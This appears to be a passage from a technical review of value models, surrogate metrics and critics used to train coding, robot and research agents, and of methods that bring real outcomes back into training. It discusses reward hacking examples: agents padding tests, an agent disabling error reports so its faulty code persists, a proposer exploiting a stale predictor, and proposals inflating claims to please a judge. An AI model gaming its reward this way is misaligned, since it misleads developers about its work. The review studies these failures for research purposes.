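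Data from DoorDash suggest one source of the bias. Observational records show how the *level* of an outcome develops, such as how much a user active this month will use the service next month. A treatment *effect* is a difference between two levels and may develop differently. Hartog and colleagues tested whether the same linear relationship between early and late values could describe both levels and effects, and clearly rejected it (p = 0.000023). The effects were also generally much steadier from day to day.

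Hartog and colleagues then predicted effects on day 55 from data up to day 19. Models fitted to the effects in past experiments were substantially more accurate than models fitted to levels. This is a concern for value models, because developers fit them to levels, such as how often changes last, and then use them to estimate how much better one action is than another.

Checking an index against outcomes that have already arrived in the current experiment can miss serious errors. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tested this with data on 64,000 customers from a retailer's email campaign, treating a random part of the purchase outcomes as unknown. The index's estimate of the campaign's effect was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A test comparing the index with an estimate corrected by the known outcomes flagged a problem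 in only 11% of the random splits.

The same test did detect the error in an advertising experiment with almost 14 million users. But Chen's simulations show that more data doesn't solve the problem in general. A larger sample allows the test to detect smaller errors, but it also narrows the confidence intervals, so a smaller error can make them miss the true effect. Chen therefore treats a failed test as a useful warning, but doesn't take a passed test as proof that the index is sound.

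### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

A company can usually withdraw a useless feature, but in medicine a misleading surrogate can kill patients. The well-known example of the surrogate paradox involves drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether these drugs also prevented deaths among heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular beats.

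The trial began by giving patients one of three drugs and recording their heartbeats. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 had fewer irregular beats, which was the desired response on the surrogate. Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to their drug or a placebo.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months:

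| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs were associated with about 46 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. The trial had assigned the drugs at random, so differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the additional deaths. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

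The investigators had also used the surrogate to choose each patient's treatment, since patients entered the comparison only with a drug that had suppressed their irregular beats. The trial can't show whether this selection contributed to the harm, because the comparison excluded patients who did not respond.

### Changes that nobody had optimized

A retrospective comparison measures how well a predictor works on the changes that people happened to test. At Netflix, the researchers computed the predictions after the tests, so the engineers had not designed their algorithms to raise the predicted values. The tests had five or six treatment arms on average. Choosing the best of six arms by predicted value is weak selection compared with training, which adjusts a policy thousands of times to raise its score.

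Launch decisions also require less accuracy from a value model than training does. Suppose that adding tests raises a code change's chance of lasting by 1 percentage point but the model predicts 5, while simplifying the code raises it by 3 points, as the model predicts. The model correctly predicts that both help, so a retrospective comparison of launch decisions would show perfect agreement. But an agent that has time for only one of them, and learns to maximize the prediction, will add tests and miss the larger improvement.

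Sigerson and colleagues' experts warned that a surrogate tends to work only for experiments of the same kind. One that works for notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking, and even a surrogate for notifications becomes outdated as the notifications change. Deliberately optimizing for a surrogate can also produce a new kind of change. For example, if notifications were sent every seven days to raise day-7 engagement, an earlier retrospective comparison could have shown that the metric was a good predictor, because none of the past tests used this trick.

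Social media feeds are the closest thing to sustained optimization in this evidence. Platforms train models to predict clicks, comments and other reactions, and rank posts largely by these predictions. Cunningham and colleagues report that this ranking also increases use of the platforms over the longer term. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Several platforms also saw lower retention in long-running experiments of this kind. The predictions don't account for the whole difference, because the usual ranking formulas contain many other terms, including ones for quality.

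Those other terms matter because ranking by predicted engagement also promotes bad content. In 2019, an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring system. Publishers also adapt to the ranking. That year Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups aimed at American identity groups. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement.

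Clickbait and ad farms are also attempts to win clicks, and removing the terms for them had the largest effect in Facebook's quality experiment. Sign reversals may therefore be rare in ordinary product tests but more common when someone is trying to raise the measure, as an agent does when it trains against a value model.

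## Value models trained on records of real work

Coding agents, research agents and robots produce large records of their own work. Since late 2025, several groups have trained value models on these records and used the predictions to improve the agents, in ways that range from choosing among finished attempts to using the prediction as the reward. The most detailed account concerns OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues released a critic for OpenHands. They trained it on segments of the agent's recorded work, and most of the segments had no outcome label.

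### Code survival

Whether a pull request was merged is a crude measure of what an agent did. Several segments often contribute to one pull request, and all of them get the same label, even if a later segment overwrote an earlier one or the user rewrote the code before the merge. Code survival scores each segment separately, as the fraction of the lines it added or changed that are in the merged version. A segment with 30 of its 40 lines in the merged version scores 0.75. A line counts as surviving only if the same text appears in the same file, so a good line can count as lost if the user renames a variable in it.

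Wang and colleagues linked segments to the code they produced by searching the agent's output for evidence that it had created a commit, a saved batch of changes. They left a segment unlabeled if the evidence was ambiguous. Work that never led to a commit also has no label, which is one reason labels are scarce.

The score does not account for missing code, so an agent that writes half a feature gets a perfect score if the user keeps its lines and writes the other half. The score is also at best an early surrogate for whether the code is still in use six months later.

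### Extra supervision from a judge

A few thousand labels are not much for training a critic on long records of work, so Wang and colleagues added a second source of supervision. They used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to label every segment for 24 features. Thirteen concern faults in the agent's behavior, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine concern the user's next message, if there was one, and two concern technical failures such as a network outage. They didn't show o3 whether the code had survived or the project had merged it.

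The critic is a much smaller language model, Qwen3-4B, which reads the record of a segment. It was trained to predict o3's answers for all segments and the real outcome for the few that had a label. It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. It can read at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments). More than a tenth of the segments are longer, so the beginning, which can include the user's request, is cut off.

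This design makes the value model depend on a judge again, because most segments had no survival label and the model learned mainly from o3's opinions. Wang and colleagues checked how those opinions relate to results. The table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between segments with and without each fault. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software issues that uses tests to determine whether a fix works.

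| Fault reported by o3 | SWE-bench | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −5 |
| Left the implementation incomplete | −21 | +1 |
| Tested too little | −21 | −1 |
| Kept repeating a failed action | −20 | +6 |
| Did more than the user asked | −2 | +4 |

The faults predicted failure well on the benchmark but hardly at all in real work. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier labels and the difficulty of assigning credit across a long conversation. The definition of code survival may also contribute, because incomplete work can survive in full. The strongest warning sign in real work was a user's request to undo something, which was associated with a success rate 13 points lower. But that request comes after the segment has ended, so a critic that has to score the work immediately can't use it.

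### Accuracy on real outcomes

Wang and colleagues tested the critics on 1,547 held-out segments, 1,083 of which had a survival label. Each column of the table gives the critics' AUC on one outcome, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training data | Merging | Code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

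A critic trained only to predict which attempts pass benchmark tests did not help predict what happens to code in practice. This is strong evidence that developers need records of the outcome they care about and can't substitute easily available test results.

The evidence that code survival is a better training signal than merging is weaker. The paper and the company's summary, OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), both conclude that survival is better, despite having fewer labels, because it scored 0.69 and merging scored 0.58 with the 24 features. Without the features, the scores were 0.65 and 0.64, so most of the gap comes from the features, which raised the survival score and lowered the merging score. The two scores also measure success at predicting different outcomes.

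The critic's AUC depended heavily on how the researchers turned survival into a training target, so having the right outcome in the records was not enough. The AUC was 0.69 when only segments with every line intact counted as successes. It fell to 0.54 when half the lines were enough, and to 0.51 when the critic was trained to predict the share of surviving lines by minimizing squared error. The 0.69 is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of three results on the same test segments.

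An AUC of 0.69 is modest. About 54% of all test segments counted as surviving, compared with 60% of those the critic predicted would survive. Wang and colleagues compared the critic with chance and with other versions of itself, but not with a simple baseline such as one based on the file's size and recent changes. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, a baseline of that kind beat a model that was given the code. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.69 reflects the quality of the agent's work rather than the user or the project.

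### Choosing among eight attempts

The critic's main use is to pick the best of several attempts. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran OpenHands on 500 SWE-bench tasks, four times with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four times with Claude Opus 4.5. The choice only matters for the 148 tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed. On those tasks, a random attempt succeeded 57.9% of the time and the critic's choice 73.8% of the time. Over all 500 tasks, using the critic's choices raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

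Most of this gain may come from having two models in the pool. The next table shows the percentage-point gain over a random choice when the critic picks among four attempts.

| Critic's training data | Sonnet only | Opus only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −13.6 |
| With real outcomes (survival) | +7.0 | −8.1 | +10.9 |
| With real outcomes and the 24 features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +14.8 |

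The critic trained without the 24 features helped choose among Sonnet's attempts, but it did worse than random choice on Opus's. Wang and colleagues conclude that this critic had learned cues specific to one model, and that training with the features made the critic more robust. This is an example of the comparability problem, in which a relationship that holds for one agent's work does not hold for another's.

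The best critic gained 14.8 points when the pool contained attempts from both models, but only 2.6 to 3.9 points when all the attempts came from one. In the mixed pool, a critic could do well by favoring the stronger model's style, without recognizing good work. Developers who use a single model should therefore expect gains closer to the smaller figures. Those figures are uncertain too, because there were at most 148 relevant tasks, which gives a standard error of about 4 points.

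Wang and colleagues also tried early stopping, in which the agent keeps making attempts until one scores above 0.5. This improved on a random choice by 17.7 points and took 1.35 attempts on average. But the benchmark-trained critic also gained 12.9 points this way, even though it did worse than random when choosing among finished attempts. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the early-stopping figures deserve less weight.

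OpenHands' command-line tool offers early stopping and a mode in which the agent keeps revising its work in response to the critic. Revision optimizes the critic's score more strongly than selection does, because the agent can change whatever lowers the score. The published results cover only selection and early stopping.

### Choosing which work to imitate

A critic can also select training data. Wang and colleagues built three sets of 3,673 segments, trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B to imitate each set, and measured how many of the 500 SWE-bench tasks each copy solved.

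| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Random segments | 231 (46.2%) |
| Segments with the highest critic scores | 239 (47.8%) |
| Segments whose code had fully survived | 252 (50.4%) |

This is the paper's most direct comparison between a value model and the outcome it predicts. The model trained on data selected by observed outcome solved 19 more tasks than the original model, and the one trained on data selected by prediction solved six more. Six tasks out of 500 could easily be chance, so selecting by prediction gave at most about a third of the benefit of selecting by outcome.

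Every segment in the set selected by observed survival had led to a commit, while the random and critic-selected sets came from all the recorded work, including conversations that produced no code anyone kept. Some of the advantage of observed survival may therefore come from training on committed work rather than from selecting by survival. A comparison with a random sample of committed segments would have separated the two effects.

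None of these experiments trained an agent to raise the critic's score. Selection and imitation give the agent no opportunity to look for the critic's errors. The results therefore show how accurate a critic of real coding work can be, but not how far an agent could be optimized against it.

### Robots that learn from past episodes

Outcomes are known much sooner in robotics. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The robots had 200 to 600 seconds to complete a task, and each episode was then labeled a success or failure.

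Amin and colleagues fitted a value function to these episodes by the Monte Carlo method. The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed episode, so for successful episodes the value is the negative of the time still needed. They rate an action by comparing the predictions before and after it. If the model predicts that the robot needs another 60 seconds, and 10 seconds later predicts another 40, the advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = +10, because the robot has made 20 seconds of progress in 10.

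Amin and colleagues label each recorded action by whether its advantage is above or below a threshold, adding the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy learns to reproduce both kinds of action rather than to maximize the advantage, and in use it always receives the positive label. This limits the damage from wrong predictions. If the value function overrates an action that no robot or human has ever tried, the error has no effect because the action isn't in the records, but a recorded action that it overrates can still get the wrong label.

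With this method, the robots completed more than twice as many espresso and difficult laundry tasks per hour, and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Because these results are real outcomes rather than scores, they are some of the best evidence that a value function fitted to past episodes can improve a policy.

The value function was only partly responsible for the results. Human experts sometimes took over when a robot made a mistake, and the method labeled their corrections as positive regardless of what the value function predicted. Amin and colleagues also refitted the value function on new episodes after each round of data collection, so the new outcomes helped correct it.

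*Learning While Deploying* (2026), a later project, optimizes its policy more strongly for its critic's ratings. It trains a policy for a whole fleet of robots with a critic that rates individual actions, and adjusts the policy to raise those ratings.

### Predicted experimental results as the reward

Some outcomes are expensive to measure rather than slow to arrive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that trains a language model to propose experiments on other language models. A proposal might change the learning rate or the way a model normalizes its internal signals. Testing a proposal means training a model with the change, which takes about 45 hours on a modern AI chip for a model with 486 million parameters. Reinforcement learning with 25,600 such proposals would cost more than $16 million.

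Lin and colleagues replaced most of these runs with predictions. The model they train, Qwen3.8-27B, is the proposer. A second language model, GPT-6-sol, reads records of real experiments and predicts the gain from each new proposal:

gain = loss with the standard recipe − loss with the proposed change

A lower loss means a better model, so a positive gain is an improvement. The predictor is a value model that starts with 100 records. It learns from resolved histories in its prompt rather than by regression, and its weights never change.

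The reward is the predicted gain, divided by a typical size for the task and limited to between −6 and 6 so that a few extreme predictions cannot dominate training. The proposer also gets a bonus for ideas unlike its others and a penalty for repeating an experiment or proposing one that cannot run. At three points in training, the researchers ran some of the proposer's highest-rated ideas, 100 in total, and added the measured results to the predictor's records.

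Lin and colleagues tested the proposer on models and training budgets that were not part of its training. It made four proposals in each of 78 situations. An AI agent implemented the proposals, and the researchers measured the results by training the models. The table separates ordinary language models, which write text from left to right, from diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order.

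| | Proposer before training | Proposer after training | GPT-6-sol as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, ordinary models (thousandths of a bit per byte) | −7.9 | 17.1 | 6.5 |
| Share of harmful proposals | 70% | 39% | 53% |
| Average gain, diffusion models (hundredths of a nat per token) | −4.2 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of harmful proposals | 60% | 8% | 39% |

Training on predictions clearly improved real results. The proposer did better than GPT-6-sol, whose predictions it had learned from, which suggests that GPT-6-sol is better at recognizing good experiments than at proposing them.

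The size of the trained proposer's advantage depends heavily on the Qwen3 family of models. Without it, the proposer's average gain on ordinary models falls from 17.1 to 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, another family, its proposals made the models slightly worse on average. The 60 situations with ordinary models also come from only seven combinations of model and training budget, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent situations would.

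### How the predictor failed when nobody updated it

Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer against a predictor that kept its original 100 records throughout. At several stages they ran the proposer's experiments and checked how often the predictor had picked the better of two proposals for the same situation, which guessing would do half the time.

After 16 training steps, the predictor was right 72% of the time. After 128 steps, it was right only 37% of the time, so the proposer would have learned more from the opposite of its predictions. Accuracy fell because the proposer had moved toward proposals that the unchanged predictor got wrong. In the main system, which received new results during training, the figure was still 61%.

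In one example, the proposer changed how much text NanoChat processes before each update of its weights during training. The 100 records contained no example of this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25, when the true value was about −1.46. The share of the proposer's NanoChat experiments that used the change rose from about 30% at first to 79% by step 64.

This is overoptimization against a predictor of factual outcomes, measured with real experiments. But when the predictor had 200 records from the start and received no updates, the proposer still reached an average gain of 14.8 on ordinary models after 96 steps, compared with 17.1 for the updated system.

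### Predictions that enter the record

Before the proposer suggests an experiment, the system gives it up to eight earlier ones with their results. Because the researchers had only 100 real records for 40 training tasks, the system draws these examples from the proposer's own ideas as well as the real records. For experiments that nobody ran, it uses the predicted gain as the result.

These synthetic results do not go into the predictor's records, which contain only measured outcomes. The predictor therefore never uses its own predictions as evidence, whereas with bootstrapping it would.

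The proposer trains on a pool that began with 100 real results. Each round of training adds about 2,000 proposals scored by the predictor, so after one round predictions outnumber measurements by about twenty to one. The measured results of later experiments go to the predictor but not into this pool. If the predictor overrates a change and an experiment later shows that the change does harm, the proposer's training data can still show it as a success.

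The synthetic results could also make the predictor's errors easier to exploit, because they partly show the proposer which changes the predictor scores highly. Suppose a history shows a gain for the harmful NanoChat change. The same predictor produced that gain and sets the reward, so a similar proposal will probably earn a high reward, and the proposer learns to rely on the history. A history of real results would have shown a loss, which would sometimes have contradicted the reward.

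How much this matters in practice is unknown, because Lin and colleagues' comparisons vary the predictor's records but not the proposer's histories. The proposer did well in the final tests, where all the histories contained real results, so the synthetic histories didn't prevent it from doing well. It might still have done better or worse without them.

### Citation counts as a reward

Lin and colleagues could check a prediction by running an experiment, but the influence of a research idea takes years to become clear. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues measure influence by citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, then trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

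Training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 58.1% to 77.3%, and of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper regardless of which was shown first. On papers published in 2025, after the training period, the two models scored 80.9% and 83.1%. The improvement also persisted when both papers were linked to the same faculty member, so the models had not simply learned to recognize famous researchers. But the pairs leave out close cases, and the newest papers had had little time to collect citations.

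Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge as the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. The model reads a recent paper and proposes several ideas for follow-up work, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Three other language models evaluated the result by voting on whether the trained or the original model had the better idea. The control was a second version trained with the same 4-billion-parameter judge before that judge had learned anything about citations. The table gives the results for the larger of two proposers, which has 30 billion parameters. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

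| Judge that supplied the reward | Win rate, papers from the training period | Win rate, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |

In the control, an ordinary language-model judge with no information about outcomes produced most of the improvement. Learning from citations added 8.5 points on papers from the training period and 12.5 on later ones. But language models evaluated this gain too, and they may share the judge's preferences. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas, and none of them has a citation count.

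The judge also had to score a different kind of text from the abstracts it was trained on, which described completed research. The proposer's abstracts describe research that nobody has done, so it can raise its score by describing a more impressive result without anyone having to obtain it.

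## Methods that bring the real outcome back into training

Lin and colleagues kept their predictor useful by running 100 of the proposed experiments and adding the measured results to its records. Developers can also bring real outcomes back into training in other ways, or limit the damage while outcomes are missing. MONA instead keeps later outcomes out of training and relies on an overseer's foresight. The methods below differ mainly in how many outcomes reach training and whose actions led to them.

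| Method | Real outcomes that reach training |
|---|---|
| Averaging completed attempts, without a critic | The result of every attempt |
| Forecasting events that have already resolved | The result of every event, none of which the model influenced |
| Refitting the critic | Results of earlier versions of the agent |
| Auditing a random sample | Enough results to correct an average |
| Pessimistic critics, ensembles and limits on policy change | None beyond the original records |

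### Dropping the critic

If every attempt can run to its end, training doesn't need a critic at all. GRPO has a model attempt the same task K times and compares each result with the group's average:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

The method subtracts the average result from each attempt's result and usually also divides by the standard deviation of the results. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25 before the division. The method makes no predictions, so there are no prediction errors to exploit, though the outcome may still be a poor measure of what the developers want. However, it gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

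Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found a way to credit individual steps without a learned critic. They return to the state before each step of a mathematical solution, have the current model finish the solution several times from there, and average the results:

V̂(s) = [R(η₁) + … + R(η_K)]/K

Here η₁ to η_K are the completions. If two of eight completions succeed before a step and seven of eight after it, the step's credit is 0.875 − 0.25 = +0.625. With only eight completions, each estimate has a standard error of up to 0.18. But the estimates are right on average, so the policy has no systematic error to exploit.

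On two sets of mathematics problems, VinePPO outperformed both GRPO and PPO, a standard method that uses a learned critic. It matched the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, despite the extra sampling. PPO's critics were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. They had trained throughout on the current policy's results, which were available immediately, so outdated data can't explain their poor rankings.

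The extra sampling takes a lot of compute, since a solution with 20 steps and eight completions per step needs 160 additional completions. The method also has to return to earlier states. In mathematics the state is just the text so far, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that feeding the text back in may not exactly restore the model's original internal state.

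For a coding agent, the state includes the repository and the people who maintain it. A project can't merge eight versions of the same change and keep each in use for six months, so developers would see at most one of the eight results that GRPO compares. They could instead compare changes for different tasks, but then the results would partly reflect how hard each task was. A simulated repository would allow repeated attempts, but errors in the simulation would affect the reward.

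### Training on events that have already happened

Developers don't have to wait for an outcome that is already in the past. Turtel and colleagues use this in Future-as-Label, which trains a forecaster in four steps:

1. They freeze a news archive at a cutoff date and, using only articles from before that date, generate a yes-or-no question about a later event.
2. A separate language model, which training never changes, reads later articles and determines what happened. They discard questions it can't resolve with high confidence.
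3. The forecaster reads the earlier articles, reasons about the question and states a probability. It does this four times.
4. Each forecast receives its log score, and GRPO makes forecasts that beat the average of the four more likely.

Suppose the event happened and the four forecasts were 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Their log scores are −0.69, −0.51, −0.22 and −0.11, with an average of −0.38. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −0.31, −0.13, +0.16 and +0.28. Overconfidence lowers the average score in the long run. If such events happen 70% of the time, always forecasting 0.9 gives an average score of −0.76, while always forecasting 0.7 gives −0.61.

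A language model still decides what happened, and any mistakes it makes add noise. But it never sees the forecasts, so the forecaster can't mislead it. This removes one part of the judge problem.

The forecaster, Qwen3-32B, trained on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. The tests used cutoffs from February 2025 onward and included 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 or 0), so lower is better. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies.

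| | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, 500 generated questions | Calibration error, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 |

Training lowered the Brier score by 27% on Metaculus and 19% on the generated questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the original model did hardly better, so part of the gain may come from learning to be less overconfident. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs and used its data-generation platform.

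*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained the forecaster to gather its own evidence. The agent worked on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, with filters to block anything published after a question's cutoff. Training with a reward based on the Brier score improved calibration by 30–40% and reduced searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. Past events can be used to grade these actions because gathering evidence doesn't change the outcome.

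The method relies on outcomes that Turtel and colleagues describe as "independent of the model", which limits where it can be used. What happens to a code change, for example, depends on what the agent writes. Developers can use old records to score a forecast about a patch that someone submitted, but those records don't show what would have happened if the agent had written a different patch.

Applying Future-as-Label to old code changes trains a value model. The model may be well calibrated, but an agent trained on its forecasts still learns from predictions rather than real outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained only on past events and did not test feedback from a deployed model.

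### Refitting the critic

Once developers deploy the agent and observe what follows, the records start to include its own actions. When outcomes arrive quickly, developers routinely refit the value model. PPO, for example, keeps fitting its critic to the latest returns as the policy changes. If the policy starts to favor actions that the critic overrates, their poor results soon lower the critic's estimates.

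When outcomes take six months, developers who train an agent, wait for its results and then refit the critic can refit only twice a year. Submitting changes every month lets them refit more often, because results then arrive every month too, but those results come from the agent as it was six months earlier. If the agent learns in January to pad its tests, the developers won't have full results for padded changes until July, although changes that fail early provide some information sooner. Developers can compensate for this delay by training the agent less between refits, but that slows its improvement.

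Refitting can also make the critic assign a high value to a hack, as with the agent that turned off error reports and kept its faulty code in use. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) therefore screens new data before an agent learns from it. When an observed reward differs from the predicted one, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new observation and one without. The current reward and value models score both copies, and the agent keeps the observation only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

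They tested this in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with an unintended way to earn reward. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. It needed initial data without reward hacking so that the models could learn what the task was meant to reward.

Freezing the initial reward model worked equally well in five of the seven tasks but failed where that model contained errors. In one run with a four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

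Screening could be harmful if the value model is already wrong. Suppose the model overrates padded changes, and new outcomes show that padding is useless. A copy of the agent that learns from these outcomes will pad less, so the current model will give it a lower score. The agent then discards the outcomes that could have corrected the model. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated initial model can entrench bad preferences.

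### Auditing a random sample

Following every change for six months is expensive, but developers can estimate the model's average error from a sample. Suppose an agent submits 1,100 changes and the developers choose 100 at random to follow. The value model gave these an average score of 0.72, but only 61 lasted. The other 1,000, whose outcomes are unresolved, have an average score of 0.70. The model overrated the audited changes by 0.11, so the corrected estimate is

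0.70 − (0.72 − 0.61) = 0.59

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general form. Let f be the model's prediction and Y the real outcome:

estimate = average of f over the unresolved cases − average of (f − Y) over the audited cases

This makes no assumption about the quality of the model. The audit alone would give an estimate of 0.61, but the audited changes happened to score slightly higher than the others, and the correction accounts for this. With N unresolved and n audited cases, the 95% margin of error is

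±1.96 √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_f the variance of its predictions. A constant overestimate adds nothing to the margin, which depends mostly on how much the errors vary.

In the example, the audit alone has a margin of error of about ±0.10. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. If they are well calibrated except for the constant overestimate, the correction reduces the margin to ±0.08, as about 50 more audits would. If they are unrelated to the outcomes, the correction increases the margin to ±0.11. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by choosing how much weight to give the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. In the example, the estimate is 0.61 with a weight of 0, 0.60 with a weight of one half, and 0.59 with a weight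 of 1.

The audited changes must be a random sample. Suppose half the changes are in busy repositories, where the model's scores are 0.20 too high, and half are in quiet ones, where they are 0.02 too high, so the average error is 0.11. If the developers audit only busy repositories because problems surface there sooner, they will subtract 0.20 instead of 0.11 and get 0.50 instead of 0.59. They can audit some kinds of change more often than others if they know each change's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

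The correction fixes only the average score. After the developers subtract 0.11 from every score, changes in busy repositories still score 0.09 too high and those in quiet ones 0.09 too low. Subtracting the same amount from every score also doesn't affect which actions training encourages, because it cancels out like a baseline. Developers can learn from the audit that the agent is doing worse than its scores suggest, and that they should perhaps stop training, but the agent doesn't learn what to do differently. Separate corrections for busy and quiet repositories could teach it that, but each would be estimated from only about 50 outcomes, and the developers would have to know that this distinction matters.

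They may also want to refit the model on the audited outcomes. The basic method doesn't allow this, because it assumes the model wasn't trained on them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a way to use the same outcomes for both purposes, and reports that this consistently gives more precise results than reserving some of them for fitting.

Auditing saves money but doesn't shorten the wait for real outcomes. As with the long-running experiments on online platforms, the audit's result applies to work submitted months ago. The agent has since trained further against the value model, so the model may now overrate the agent's changes by more than 0.11.

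### Estimating how a different policy would do

A related method estimates a policy's performance before anyone deploys it. Suppose an agent chose a thorough fix at random in 25% of past cases, and developers want to know what would happen if it always chose one. The value model predicts that 80% of thorough fixes last, but 60% actually do.

The estimate starts with the prediction of 0.80 for every case. In the cases where the agent chose the thorough fix, the developers add the observed error, which averages −0.20, divided by the 25% chance of that choice. This adds an average of −0.80 in a quarter of the cases, or −0.20 overall, so the estimate is 0.60.

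Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proved that such an estimate is accurate if either the model of rewards or the model of the past policy is good. If the developers mistakenly put the chance of observing an outcome at 50%, the correction would be only −0.10. But if the value model were right, its errors would average zero and the mistake would not bias the estimate. A random audit is similar, except that the developers set the chance of observing an outcome and so know it exactly.

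Dudík and colleagues studied single decisions. When an agent makes many decisions in a row, few recorded cases match everything a new policy would have done. If each of 20 decisions has a 50% chance of matching, only about one case in a million matches on all 20. The records also contain no outcomes for actions the old agent never took.

The records can also mislead when users choose which agent gets which task. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) note that the difficulty of a repository may affect both which coding assistant a developer uses and whether its patch succeeds. They prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, together with replays of what each model would have written, is enough to estimate how well each one would do. A large log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise, but the estimate is valid without it. The proof assumes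 that each model writes a single response and that the replayed responses resemble some in the experiment, so it doesn't cover an agent that edits a repository over many rounds.

### Pessimistic critics and ensembles

While outcomes are missing, developers can try to make the critic's errors harder to exploit. One approach is pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as lowering the effective reward where the reward model is uncertain.

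In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure uncertainty by how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network does this poorly for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. They trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, then used three rules to choose among 512 answers to problems from three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

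| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but ignoring the reward model worked best on the two less familiar ones. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the reward model and penalty combined still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of answers grew. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the answer the reward model scored highest was wrong and lacked the required final line, while the penalty favored answers in the usual format.

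Penalizing unfamiliar work would not stop an agent from padding its tests. Half the recorded changes in that example were heavily tested, so a padded change looks familiar even though its score is wrong.

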